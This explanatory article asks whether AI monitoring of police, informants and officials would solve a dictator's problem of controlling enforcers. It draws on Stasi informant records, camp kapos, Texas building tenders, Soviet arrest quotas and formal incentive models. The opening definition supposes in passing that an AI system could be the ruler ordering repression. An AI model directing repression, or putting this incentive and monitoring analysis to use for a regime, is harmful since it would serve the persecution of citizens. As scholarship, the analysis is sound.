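# AI surveillance of police, informants and officials, and whether it solves a ruler's problem of controlling them

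## Rulers, enforcers and the claim about AI monitoring

AI surveillance of enforcers is the use of artificial intelligence to watch the police officers, soldiers, guards, informants and officials through whom a ruler controls a population. A ruler is the person, group or AI system that orders repression, and an enforcer is anyone who carries it out. The same cameras and phone records can also be used to watch citizens, but for a different purpose. Enforcers can idle, take bribes or change sides when nobody sees them, and this has always been a weakness of dictatorships. If software could be used to monitor enforcers, a ruler might be able to rely on them. Some scholars think that this would remove one of the few limits on what rulers can do.

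### Why rulers delegate repression

No ruler can watch everyone himself, and the number of helpers he needs varies a great deal. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, a comparative study of autocracies' security agencies, Greitens calculated that there was one member of the internal security staff for every 10,000 inhabitants in Chad under Habré and one for every 2,000 for the Gestapo around 1940. East Germany had one officer for every 166 inhabitants, or one person for every 67 counting informants. In a country of 20 million people, those ratios would mean about 2,000, 10,000, 120,000 and 300,000 enforcers (illustrative arithmetic, not Greitens's), and even 2,000 is more than a ruler can know personally.

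Local knowledge is another reason to delegate. In *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, Padró i Miquel and Yared model a government that hands the prevention of riots, protests or tax evasion to someone better placed to do it. A neighbourhood policeman, for example, may know which flat contains a printing press when a minister does not. The government in the model can also use force itself, but this hurts both sides, so the government has reason to keep delegating even when the delegate performs poorly.

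Political thinkers saw long ago that this dependence constrains rulers. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) begins with David Hume's remark that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who guarded him, "like men, by their opinion". In the twentieth century, Hannah Arendt made a similar point, that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs the secret police and its informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with that passage.

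Delegation is risky because people strong enough to hold down a population are often strong enough to remove the ruler. Greitens calls coercive institutions both a dictator's last defence and his chief obstacle to survival. Svolik counts direct or indirect military participation in about 30 percent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008, but the risk varied widely. Soldiers helped to install or remove roughly two of every three Latin American leaders in that period, while the communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe, without any AI, kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence.

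Controlling the security forces tends to involve a trade-off, which Greitens describes as a "coercive dilemma". A ruler who fears a coup splits his security forces into rival agencies and recruits them from a narrow group, so that no single agency can overthrow him. Agencies built that way are poor at gathering intelligence about the wider population, and their members have incentives to escalate violence. A ruler who fears popular unrest needs one broad, well-informed service, but that kind of service could turn on him. AI monitoring appeals to rulers partly because it might let them avoid this choice by relying on a single capable agency and watching it so that it doesn't turn on them.

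### The policeman and the list of names

Economists describe the ruler's difficulty as a principal-agent problem. A principal (the ruler) needs an agent (the enforcer) to act for him, but their interests differ and he cannot see everything the agent does. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a paper that applies the theory to public administration, lists among the theory's standard assumptions that the agent's action must make a real difference to the outcome, and that the principal cannot observe the action directly and so has to infer it from the outcome.

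Suppose a ministry sends a policeman into a district to collect the names of everyone who attended a banned meeting, and he returns with twelve. The ministry cannot tell from the list alone how he produced it. He may have found all twelve people who attended, or he may have copied twelve names from last year's list without investigating. He may also have found thirty people and left off eighteen because they paid him, or warned the eighteen who mattered to the opposition and handed in the other names.

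Moral hazard is the part of the principal-agent problem that arises because the agent's actions are hidden. Paying for results, the obvious remedy, fails quickly here. If the ministry pays for each name reported, it will get many names, some of them of innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the same problem on the scale of a whole state. Local officials may shape their reports to suit their leaders, suppressing alerts and underreporting incidents when leaders demand stability, and inflating the signs of threat when leaders demand vigilance.

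### Shirking, extortion and defection

The three bad versions of the policeman's afternoon are different failures, and a ruler who wants to catch them needs different evidence for each.

Shirking means doing less work than the ruler ordered, or only pretending to do it. The afternoon in the café is an example. To detect shirking, the ministry needs evidence of effort, such as where the policeman went, how long he stayed and whom he questioned. A location record provides some of this evidence, but a policeman can stand in the right street for three hours without questioning anyone. The ministry therefore also needs to check the quality of the list, usually by sending a second person to repeat part of the work.

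Extortion means using delegated power to take money or favours from the population for personal gain. The policeman who sold eighteen omissions from the list may have worked harder than anyone else in the station, and his location record will look good. Evidence of the payments, or testimony from someone who paid, would expose him, but cash leaves little trace, and the people who bought their way off the list have good reason to keep quiet because they got what they paid for. Someone who paid to escape a false accusation is more likely to complain, if there is somebody safe to complain to.

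Defection means refusing orders, standing aside or joining the ruler's opponents. The policeman who warns the organisers defects in a small and secret way, and the evidence is in his contacts. Rulers most fear that officers will stay in their barracks while a crowd fills the square. This is obvious without AI once it happens, so monitoring would help only if it warned the ruler beforehand. At that point the officers may have done nothing wrong and may not know themselves what they will do. The system would have to predict their behaviour, which is much harder than recording where they have been.

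*Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model of rulers and their security agencies, gives a reason to think that extortion harms a ruler, even one who regards it as the mildest of these failures or as a cheap way of paying the police. The security agent in the model can enrich himself through "politics", using his influence to take some of what the ruler gains from power, or through "corruption", which takes nothing from the ruler directly. The ruler is better off, and more likely to stay in power, when politics is the only temptation than when the agent can choose between the two, because opportunities for corruption distort the incentives of the agency that is supposed to prevent threats. Surprisingly, the agent is also better off without the choice. This result comes from a stylised game, not from police records. If it holds in practice, a ruler would gain something even from a monitoring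 system that caught only bribes.

Armed enforcers sometimes challenge a ruler openly. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) considers regimes that face mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, which only the military can defeat. Officers then demand more autonomy and a say in policy, and threaten to intervene if the government breaks the resulting compromise. The paper also traces this problem to moral hazard. But once a general has stated his demand, surveillance tells the ruler nothing new about it. It might expose a plot behind the demand, but it would not weaken the general's bargaining position, because the ruler would still need the army.

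### What privilege buys

Rulers can keep enforcers in line with privileges as well as threats. In privilege-based co-optation, a ruler wins the service of part of a population by giving it a better life than the rest, which it loses if it disobeys. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) mentions a familiar form of this, public spending on a narrow elite to prevent a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence over institutions, points to states that live on oil revenue and can spend it to keep social elites and the military loyal.

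Suppose the ruler gives our policeman a flat in a good district, access to a hospital that has medicines, and a school place for his daughter. His privilege premium is the difference between this life and the one he would lead after dismissal. If he is certain that nobody will ever find out about the eighteen omissions, he keeps both the flat and the bribe. The flat may make him grateful, which has some value to the ruler, but it gives him no incentive to obey, because he has it whether he obeys or not. Privilege disciplines only an enforcer who expects the ruler to catch him. The detection probability is the chance that the ruler catches a misbehaving enforcer in the period in which he misbehaves. The lower it is, the larger the premium has to be.

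Strictly, the policeman's own estimate of that chance is what counts. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any moment. Citizens who believe the state might be watching restrain themselves well beyond what it can actually monitor. Police officers are probably harder to bluff, since some of them operate the cameras.

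The policeman also has to believe that he will keep the flat if he behaves. Padró i Miquel and Yared model this difficulty by assuming that the government has only a limited ability to commit itself in advance. A ruler who withdraws flats on a whim, or because of faulty software, weakens the bargain, since a loyal policeman who expects to lose the flat anyway may as well take the bribe.

### The claim and its conditions

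Feldstein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, writes that one advantage of AI for autocratic leaders is that it "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems". In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, Feldstein adds that AI repression can be expensive to develop but is cheaper and less politically risky than relying wholly on old-fashioned security forces. This second argument is about needing less human labour, so one can accept it and still doubt that AI makes the remaining enforcers more loyal.

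The claim about AI monitoring concerns human enforcers who stay at their posts. They can still disobey, but monitoring is meant to change what they expect to happen if they do. Replacing them with machines, the "robot soldiers" Arendt wrote of, removes the choice to disobey.

The claim has two parts. The first is that AI monitoring makes co-opted enforcers reliable, so a ruler who pays them well and watches them closely gets the work he ordered, without bribes or mutiny. The second is that this frees rulers from having to keep the people who carry out repression willing to continue, which used to limit what rulers could do. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns of the loss of that limit, describes it as operating both through whole forces, which can overthrow a government or let it fall, and through individuals, who can refuse an order. The second part of the claim depends on the first but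 does not automatically follow from it, because a ruler with perfectly obedient police still has to provide their flats.

For the first part to be true, five conditions have to hold together:

1. The enforcer's conduct is visible. The system has to pick up evidence of the particular failure the ruler cares about, which for extortion means the payment and for defection means something that precedes the act.
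2. The errors are tolerable. The system must not miss so much that misconduct stays safe, or accuse so many loyal enforcers that loyalty stops paying.
3. Watched people change their behaviour, and change it in the direction the ruler wants. Learning to take bribes out of range of the microphone does not count.
4. Someone trustworthy acts on the findings. The people who read the alerts are enforcers too, with friends, debts and ambitions of their own.
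5. Loyalty survives a crisis. A flat that depends on the regime is worth little to a policeman who expects the regime to be gone by the end of the month.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the strongest case against the second condition. Any predictive system has to set a threshold for calling someone a risk, and when real threats are rare, even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people. They are writing about the surveillance of citizens, and their argument applies only in part to enforcers, because a ruler has a list of his policemen but not of his dissidents. They grant that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings but say it is far less reliable when it has to search a population for people who might be dangerous. Checking whether a named officer was at his post therefore looks much easier than picking out the officers who would defect next year.

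Weak enforcement can undo the benefit of good monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that a system records nine bribes in ten, but a superior acts on only one report in three because he likes some of the men or takes a share himself. A policeman then has a three in ten chance of losing his flat as punishment for any one bribe. Better cameras would raise that chance to one in three at most.

The conditions also matter more for some of the three failures than for others. Whether loyalty survives a crisis has little bearing on whether officers skip work, but it largely determines whether they defect. AI monitoring could therefore make a police force punctual and fairly honest without settling whether it would fire on a crowd. Greitens observes that agents who balk at a crackdown can topple a dictator, so a ruler whose police had only stopped taking bribes would still face the limit that the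 second part of the claim says he has escaped.

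## What enforcers did when rulers could not watch them

Judging what AI monitoring would add for a ruler requires knowing how enforcers behaved without it. Historians know most about enforcers whose rulers lost control of the files, usually because the regime fell or a court demanded them. East German informants, privileged prisoners and the Soviet secret police of the 1930s are among the best-documented cases, though none closely resembles an ordinary police force.

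### Informants in East Germany

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police. Alongside its own officers, it used "unofficial collaborators", civilians who reported secretly to an officer called a handler. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimated that there were about 189,000 of them in 1989 and 620,000 over the state's whole existence. The glossary of the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, states that most served out of political conviction, seldom for material gain, and more rarely still because of blackmail. Their history is therefore better evidence about secret work that nobody observes closely than about what rulers can get by offering privileges.

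The figure of 189,000 counts files, including those of informants who reported little or nothing. For its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), BStU, the federal agency that then kept the Stasi's papers, read the files of all 144 informants of one loosely supervised type in the district of Nordhausen. Thirteen files contained no reports. Fifty-one informants had reported only on matters connected with their jobs, and 43 had also reported from their private lives. According to the report, the Stasi's statistics had always included large numbers of registered informants who were doing nothing and whose files lay for long periods in their handlers' steel cabinets.

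The Stasi checked its informants both before and after recruiting them. In a chapter of Henke and Engelmann's *Aktenlage* (1995), a volume on the Stasi's files, Müller-Enbergs follows the 1985 recruitment of a woman code-named "Stephana", whom the Potsdam office wanted for reports on the Catholic clergy. Her future handler requested an internal records search, traced her relatives, and collected a copy of her personnel file and reports that other informants had written about her. He then held trial conversations, in which she was already giving him information, before his head of department approved the recruitment. Once an informant was recruited, the rules required regular secret checks on their honesty. The Stasi also placed several informants in the same church or opposition group without telling them about one another, so they often reported on each other.

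Handlers faced checks too. Superiors approved their work plans, and inspectors turned up unannounced to read their files and see how they prepared and ran their meetings. The Stasi regarded its district office in Nauen as above average. When inspectors visited in 1986, they praised its recruitment of informants with contacts among the regime's opponents, but asked why so many of its informants were not meeting any handler.

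Much of the information from Stasi informants was of little use. In 1957 the Stasi's leadership judged 90 percent of it unusable. Many reports held only generalities or described the popular mood. The network had also given no warning of preparations for the uprising of June 1953. The Stasi reacted by recruiting so fast that in August 1954 its leaders calculated that, at that pace, half of all citizens would have served as informants by 1963. Erich Mielke, the minister from 1957, still called the poor relevance of the information the "main problem" in 1972, and two years later he complained that the number of reports counted for too much. Some of this was shirking, but an honest informant in a quiet factory may have had nothing to report.

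Outright invention seems to have been much rarer. Müller-Enbergs found that handlers sometimes registered people as informants without their knowledge, mostly in the 1950s. The handler was typically very young, and the file held a few thin reports that he had written himself and presented as the informant's oral accounts. Routine inspections usually exposed such cases within a year. At a conference that Henke and Engelmann document, Siegfried Mampel, a former target of the Stasi in West Berlin, said that its agents had reported, and been paid for, operations against him that never took place. Engelmann replied that systematic fraud of this kind was unthinkable in the 1970s and 1980s.

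Engelmann may be right, but his confidence depends on how good the inspections were, because an undiscovered fake would look like any other file. In a draft conference speech, Mielke (1972) complained that officers had never thoroughly checked a large number of informants, including especially important ones, despite repeated orders. He added that the Stasi had been forced to drop a relatively high number of those who knew its secret meeting places, because they were dishonest or refused to go on. The Stasi's own dictionary, the *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (MfS 1985), lists continued dishonesty and working as a double agent among the standard grounds for ending work with an informant.

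An informant could also change sides without his handler noticing. One informant, code-named "Rolf", confessed to Michael Beleites, the environmentalist he was supposed to report on, and the two agreed to write reports together that would make Beleites look harmless. To his handler, Rolf would have looked like an informant who kept his appointments and delivered his reports on time. The case is public because Beleites later wrote about it.

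The ministry responded to most of these problems by adding rules, which Müller-Enbergs argues was partly self-defeating. Handlers could not follow every rule and still get information, so they met informants outside the approved flats, took oral reports and wrote them up later from memory. In October 1988 Mielke was still complaining about reports written from memory. Software that flagged every breach of procedure would have flagged many officers who were trying to do their jobs.

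### Prisoners set over other prisoners

In Nazi concentration camps the SS appointed prisoners to run barracks, offices, infirmaries and work squads. The best known were the kapos, who headed the work squads. They escaped the heaviest labour, ate and slept better than the others, and had a much better chance of surviving. Many stole from other prisoners' rations, and many beat prisoners to keep the post. In 1944 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told a group of generals that the arrangement worked because a kapo who no longer satisfied the SS went back to sleep among the men he had forced to work, and he knew they would kill him on the first night.

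Even so, the SS could not count on the prisoners it appointed. At Buchenwald, communist prisoners took over many of the posts. They used those in the camp office and the infirmary to take comrades off transport lists and put other prisoners on in their place. The lists still had the right number of names, so the SS could not easily tell that the names had changed. Historians know about this largely from survivors and post-war trials. This evidence shows that such resistance was possible even under extreme threat, but nobody knows what share of functionaries took part, or what share stole.

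Until the 1980s, Texas prisons used some prisoners to control the others. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ruiz v. Estelle*, a summary of the lawsuit that ended the practice, describes how the state made up for a shortage of guards by appointing prisoners as "building tenders", with broad authority to discipline the rest. The authorities issued them pistols and carbines. The building tenders became a favoured class and routinely handed out harsh and arbitrary punishment. Former prisoners have also described building tenders taking money, food and sex from the men under them, but these accounts do not establish how common this was.

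A 1973 state law prohibited any prisoner from supervising or disciplining another. According to The Texas Observer (1978), the prison department responded that its building tenders were something like janitors, who kept the cell blocks clean and carried the keys. The Texas Observer also printed an allegation that tenders harassed "writ writers", prisoners who took the department to court, by planting contraband on them. If that is true, the tenders were abusing their power partly for the department's benefit, and its officials had a reason not to watch them closely.

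The prisoner David Ruiz sued in 1972. The trial began in October 1978, lasted a year and heard 349 witnesses, according to the Tarlton Law Library's *Ruiz v. Estelle*. Judge William Wayne Justice condemned brutality by both guards and building tenders in a 249-page decision, The Texas Observer (1981) reported. The state then had to dismantle the tender system and hire more guards.

Violence rose after that. Marquart and Crouch's *Judicial Reform and Prisoner Control* used observation inside one penitentiary and its disciplinary reports, and found more violence both among prisoners and between prisoners and guards once the court's order took effect. *Crowding, Social Control, and Prison Violence* gives statewide figures. From 1980 to 1983 Texas had 0.47 violent deaths a year per 1,000 prisoners, less than half of California's 1.01, but in 1984 it had an unprecedented 25 homicides among its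 prisoners. Crowding cannot explain the rise, because the reforms had reduced it. A summary in the NCJRS, the US Justice Department's library of research on crime, attributes the violence to gangs that moved into the power vacuum, and counts 52 killings between January 1984 and September 1985. The summary is about a single prison, Eastham, but since the whole system had 25 homicides in 1984, the 52 are almost certainly a statewide total.

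The building tenders probably had kept the peace to some extent, but the assault figures overstate how well they did so. Before the court order, the officials who recorded violence worked for a department that denied the tenders had any authority, so beatings by tenders probably often went unrecorded. Killings are harder to hide, and they did increase after the order. Staffing also matters, since according to the NCJRS summary Eastham was still short of staff even after officials had isolated the gang leaders and violence had fallen. The difficulty for a ruler is that Texas could not easily remove its privileged enforcers even after a court had established in detail what they did, and better detection would not have supplied the guards to replace them.

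### Soviet police under quotas

At the end of July 1937 the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry, which included the secret police) issued Order No. 00447 against former kulaks (peasants the state had classed as rich), criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements". The order gave each region one number for executions, about 76,000 in total, and another for sentences to camps or prison, about 193,000 in total. The operation was supposed to take four months. Panels of three officials sentenced people in their absence, often based on a few pages.

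Regional chiefs could not exceed their quotas on their own authority, but many asked Moscow to raise them. By the time the leadership stopped the operation in November 1938, the panels had sentenced roughly 767,000 people, according to historians who worked in the Soviet archives after 1991. About 387,000 of them were sentenced to death, five times the number originally set.

Leaders in Moscow could see how many people each region had arrested, but they could not independently check whether those people had opposed the government. An officer with a few weeks to meet his arrest quota had little time to look for conspirators. He could take names from card indexes of former kulaks, priests and ex-convicts, write the confessions himself and beat people until they signed. An officer who arrested too few people risked arrest as a saboteur. The NKVD was also thinly spread, which may have made the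 card indexes more attractive. Greitens calculates that the Soviet Union had one internal security employee for every 5,830 inhabitants, far fewer per person than East Germany had.

Historians disagree about whether the NKVD was failing Stalin when it did this. Some think he wanted to be rid of whole categories of people, whatever any of them had done, in which case an officer working through a card index was obeying him. Others think he believed the conspiracies were real and that false confessions misled him, since each person falsely accused named others. The decree that ended the operation blamed the NKVD for careless investigations and for relying on confessions. But Stalin had approved the beatings himself, so the decree is weak evidence of what he wanted.

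On either view the officers were working hard. A monitoring system could most easily have collected records of their hours, movements and arrests, and those records would have made the most destructive officers look like the best. To learn who was guilty, Moscow would have needed someone outside the NKVD to re-examine cases, but the three-man panels had taken that job from the ordinary courts.

### Older ways of controlling enforcers

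Rulers most often responded by having several agencies watch one another. Greitens's examples include Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the Philippines under Marcos, South Korea under Park Chung-hee, and Chile from 1973 to 1977. Iraq had four intelligence and security bodies and four separate armed forces, and nobody coordinated them. This is one side of the coercive dilemma, in which a ruler gains protection against coups but gets poor intelligence and more violence. Poor intelligence contributes to the violence because officers who do not know which people are dangerous hurt many people instead of a few. Their careers and their social distance from the population also give them reasons to use more violence.

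In the other cases compared, a single authority coordinated the security services: East Germany after 1953, Taiwan after 1955, Chile after 1977 and South Korea under Chun Doo-hwan. Chile is especially informative because the same dictatorship switched from one arrangement to the other. Violence in Chile was high in the early years and then fell, as it did in Taiwan, while in the Philippines it grew worse as the dictatorship went on.

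Other factors could explain this pattern. By 1977 the Chilean junta had already killed, imprisoned or driven out many of its opponents, so it had less reason to kill. Greitens treats the level of popular threat as the main rival explanation, but objects that it ignores the ruler's fear of his own security forces. Unified services may also have gathered better intelligence partly because they had more people to collect it. Among the countries for which Greitens gives both structure and staffing, the unified services were much larger relative to population, with one member for every 132 inhabitants in Taiwan, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines and one for every 5,090 in Iraq.

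Another method was to place a watcher beside each commander. In the Red Army, an order at times had to be signed by both the commander and a political commissar. This made it harder for an officer to turn his troops against the party, but it divided command in battle, and the commissars, as enforcers themselves, also had to be watched. The Soviet leadership restored the system in 1941 and abolished it again in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

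Imperial China moved its magistrates every few years and barred them from serving in their home provinces, to keep them from forming local loyalties. Magistrates arrived as strangers, sometimes unable to understand the local dialect, and had to depend on clerks and runners who stayed in the district. These men lived largely on fees and bribes from the population. Rotation protected the throne from its magistrates, but the clerks and runners continued much of the extortion.

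Another remedy was to recruit outsiders, such as the mamelukes in Hume's remark about the sultan of Egypt. Egypt's rulers bought boys abroad as slaves and trained them as soldiers, partly because the boys had no families or allies in the country. In 1250 the mamelukes killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt themselves.

Holding hostages worked better, at least in Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns made regional lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital, Edo, and live there themselves, usually every other year. This helped keep the lords obedient for more than two centuries, though the journeys and second households took much of their income. But there were only a few hundred lords, and a ruler with 100,000 policemen can hardly house all their families. A threat against hostages also loses its force once people doubt that the ruler will be in power to carry it out.

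Using outsiders or hostages doesn't help a ruler see what his enforcers do. The aim is to make their fate depend on his. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model how far that can go when a ruler has no monitoring at all. He gives a security agency a budget B. The agency spends an amount S on protecting him and keeps the rest, and he can neither detect nor punish the theft. Each unit of spending adds α to the probability that the regime survives, and if it falls, the agency loses a share γ of what it has taken. The agency then does best for itself by choosing

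S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

or by spending nothing if that number is negative. Even if γ is 1, so that the agency would lose everything along with the ruler, it still keeps half the budget. It protects the regime in order to protect its own gains, and an agency that spent everything on protection would have no gains to protect.

In this model, a ruler with a less dependent agency spends more and gets less. Suppose, for illustration, that his total wealth is 1, that α is 1, and that he knows how competent the agency is. If the agency would lose everything in a collapse, the model's equations give a budget of 0.5, of which 0.25 goes on protection. If it could keep a fifth of its gains, perhaps in a foreign bank, the ruler raises the budget to 0.625 but only about 0.19 goes on protection. He pays 25 percent more for 25 percent less. (The arithmetic is illustrative and not taken from the paper.)

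Dragu and Gieczewski offer the example of the Stasi, which grew throughout the 1980s, was by their account riddled with corruption, and did not stop the protests of 1989. The example fits their model only loosely, because Müller-Enbergs documents idle informants and poor reports, not officers pocketing the budget. The model is more useful as a worst case, because real rulers could usually detect some misconduct even without AI monitoring, which would help them detect more.

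### How common each failure was

Of the three failures, only shirking has usable numbers, and even these do not measure how often it happened. About 9 percent of the Nordhausen files (13 of 144) contained no reports, but some of those files may have lost pages, and someone who made no effort could still fill a file with reports. The 90 percent of information that the Stasi judged unusable in 1957 includes honest reports from places where nothing was happening. Low-value work was normal in the Stasi's early decades and remained a constant complaint for as long as the ministry existed, but how much of it was deliberate is unknown.

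There is no comparable evidence on extortion. It appears wherever enforcers, such as kapos and building tenders, directly controlled other people's food, safety or punishment, and testimony suggests that it was routine. But victims had good reason to keep quiet at the time, and the Texas officials who could have counted cases denied that the tenders had any power to abuse.

Defection is the hardest to count. Cases like Rolf's become known mainly when someone involved talks about them later, so any count would be too low by an unknown amount. Open defection also tends to happen all at once. In October 1989, local Stasi offices that had carried out orders for decades ignored an instruction to begin mass arrests, according to Dragu and Gieczewski. A low rate of disobedience in quiet years is therefore a poor predictor of how enforcers behave in a crisis.

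These gaps make it hard to measure what AI monitoring would achieve. Nearly all the historical figures count only misconduct that somebody discovered. A better system would uncover more of it, so recorded misconduct could rise in the first year even if enforcers were behaving better, and a before-and-after comparison would make the system look like a failure. A fairer test would be to count outcomes that are hard to hide and can be measured without the monitoring system, such as killings in prisons, or to have someone repeat a random sample of the enforcers' work.

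## How much privilege it takes to keep an enforcer loyal

Himmler's threat to the kapos worked, to the extent that it did, because a kapo who lost his post could expect to die. A policeman who loses a good flat suffers far less, so a ruler who relies on flats has to catch misconduct more often or hand out better flats. Economists worked out this trade-off in the 1970s and 1980s for governments fighting bribery and firms with idle staff, but the same arithmetic applies to a ruler and his police.

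### The price of honesty

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, propose two ways to stop enforcers from selling their powers. A government can pay them more and monitor them, so that they gain more by staying honest. Or it can let them claim compensation jointly with victims, so that they earn money by enforcing the law. In repression, the closest equivalent to this second method is paying police for each name they report, which tempts them to invent names. Higher pay with monitoring is the relevant method for privilege-based co-optation.

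A simple version of it needs four quantities. Suppose a policeman can gain g from one act of misconduct, such as taking a bribe to leave names off his list. The ruler catches him in the same period with probability q, the detection probability. If that happens, the policeman keeps the bribe but loses his privilege premium, v, from the next period on. The last quantity, d, is how much he values the next period compared with this one. At d = 0.9, 100 next year is worth 90 to him now, and 100 the year after is worth 81. Losing v in every future year therefore costs him

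v·d + v·d² + v·d³ + … = v·d/(1 − d).

He suffers this loss only if the ruler catches him, so the expected cost of the bribe is q times that amount. He stays honest if the expected cost is at least as large as g, which means

v ≥ g(1 − d)/(q·d).

The threshold is the same if the enforcer plans to take a bribe every year, because he faces the same choice each year he keeps his post.

With g = 100 and d = 0.9, a detection probability of 0.05 requires a premium of about 222 a year, more than twice the bribe. At 0.5 the premium falls to about 22. The table gives more values, including those for an enforcer who values next year only half as much as this one. (All the figures are illustrative arithmetic.)

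| Detection probability q | Premium needed at d = 0.9 | Premium needed at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 222 | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 400 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 200 |
| 1.00 | 11 | 100 |

Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in detection. Raising the detection probability from 5 to 6 percent lets the ruler cut the premium by 37 units, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent saves less than half a unit. A ruler who knows almost nothing about his police would therefore gain a lot even from a crude system, and one whose service already inspects its officers without warning, as the Stasi did, would gain less.

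An officer who retires next month has no future salary to lose, so in the Becker and Stigler scheme the government can set different wages for different stages of a career. For illustration, say an officer serves two years, weighs them equally, and can take a bribe of 100 in each. The ruler catches him half the time, and then takes back the bribe and dismisses him. The officer needs a wage premium of 100 in the second year to stay honest. He needs none in the first, because dismissal would already cost him the 100 he expects later. Pensions and other late rewards can therefore deter misconduct long before the ruler pays them.

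Deferring privileges until retirement works less well over a long career. At d = 0.9, a pension of 100 that is thirty years away is worth only about 4 to a recruit. The economists Akerlof and Katz found that when workers hand over no deposit at the start, it is cheaper for the employer, in a variety of simplified cases, to pay a premium than to accept shirking early in the contract. A ruler probably also has to grant some privileges before retirement.

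### Monitoring in place of privilege

In ordinary labour markets, dismissal is a weak threat if the worker can find an equally good job the next day. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from this difficulty. Each firm in their model pays extra so that its workers have something to lose. Once every firm does so, the extra pay no longer sets any of them apart, but the higher wages also reduce the number of jobs, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal hurt. Their condition for a worker not to shirk can be written as

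w ≥ rV + e + e(r + b)/q.

Here w is the wage, r the interest rate, V the lifetime value of being unemployed, e the worker's cost of effort, b the rate at which workers lose their jobs for reasons other than shirking, and q again the chance of detection. The last term has the same form as the privilege formula, with r in place of (1 − d)/d.

Two parts of this condition are missing from the simpler formula. One is V, which measures how well off a worker would be after dismissal. The higher it is, the more the employer has to pay, so firms in the model offer the lowest unemployment benefit the law allows. A ruler can likewise increase the privilege premium by improving the policeman's flat or by letting everyone else's housing decay. A policeman has little to fear from dismissal if he can quickly find work with a rival security agency, and rulers who divide their forces to prevent coups may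 create this problem.

The other addition, b, makes it possible to estimate how much arbitrary dismissals raise the premium an officer needs. If he has a 10 percent chance each year of losing the flat through a purge, a reorganisation or a false alarm in the monitoring software, the premium roughly doubles at d = 0.9 (illustrative arithmetic).

Shapiro and Stiglitz note that employers who can choose how closely to monitor can substitute stricter monitoring for higher wages. A ruler could do the same. In the example above, where the bribe is 100, a system that raised detection from 5 to 50 percent would save him 200 per enforcer per year, so he would gain if it cost less than that. A country of 20 million with East Germany's ratio of officers to population would have 120,000 enforcers, so the saving would be 24 million a year in the same units.

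In this example the enforcers are honest both before and after monitoring improves, but each now receives only a tenth of the earlier premium. When detection is poor, the ruler pays most of a policeman's income because he can't tell who is honest, so even a policeman who has never taken a bribe has a reason to want detection to stay poor. Better monitoring can therefore make the ruler richer at the expense of the privileged class.

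But a ruler might not cut the premium that far, because people who do hated or dangerous work want compensation for it even if they are honest. He might also prefer to leave the flats as they are and use the monitoring to guard against larger temptations. With a premium of 222, increasing the detection probability from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the largest gain deterred from 100 to 1,000. That could matter if a foreign intelligence service, rather than a shopkeeper, offers the money.

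Cutting the premium also leaves the ruler dependent on the surveillance system. Suppose he lowers it to 22 and officers then learn to evade the software, so that detection falls back to 5 percent. The premium then deters only gains of up to 10, whereas a premium of 222 would still deter gains of up to 100. Doubts about whether the regime will last also weaken deterrence, because they make an officer less sure of receiving next year's premium.

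The formula is more convincing for extortion than for defection. A policeman who takes bribes makes much the same choice every week and can learn how likely he is to be caught, while a soldier facing a crowd may make his choice only once. Also, g does not have to be money. The communist prisoners who altered transport lists at Buchenwald risked their lives to save their comrades, and no improvement in rations would have matched that. Most East German informants, by contrast, served out of conviction, so the Stasi could keep them with very little privilege. Detection affects the behavior of enforcers who believe in the regime, or who have a brother in the crowd, less than the formula suggests.

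### Agencies that share the ruler's fate

The ruler could dismiss the single policeman discussed so far, but a whole security agency is harder to threaten because he needs it. The agency in Dragu and Gieczewski's model faces no threat of dismissal and protects him only to keep its own takings safe. It spends S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ) on security, where B is its budget, α is its competence and γ is the share of its takings it would lose if the regime collapsed. For illustration, if B = 1 and α = 0.8, the agency spends about 0.34 when it would lose 80 percent of its takings (γ = 0.8) and 0.5 when it would lose everything (γ = 1). The regime's probability of survival is then about 0.28 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

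The wholly dependent agency spends only half its budget, B, on protecting the regime. If it spends S on protection, it keeps B − S, but it can enjoy that money only if the regime survives, which happens with probability αS. Its expected takings, (B − S)·αS, are largest when S is half of B. Up to that point, the better odds of survival are worth more to the agency than the money it gives up, and beyond it they are worth less.

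An agency with enough money out of the ruler's reach will not protect him. In the model, no budget he can afford buys any protection once γ, the share of its takings the agency would lose in a collapse, falls to 1/(1 + αW), where W is his total wealth. With W = 1 and α = 0.8, that happens when the agency could keep about 44 percent of its takings.

Open privileges don't solve the problem by themselves. Dragu and Gieczewski note that if the ruler pays part of the money as direct compensation, the agency steals that much less and ends up with the same total, unless the open pay is more than it would have stolen anyway. The kind of privilege could still matter. Officers can move a cash salary abroad, but not a place in the regime's best school. Such privileges would raise γ, and so secure some loyalty even without surveillance.

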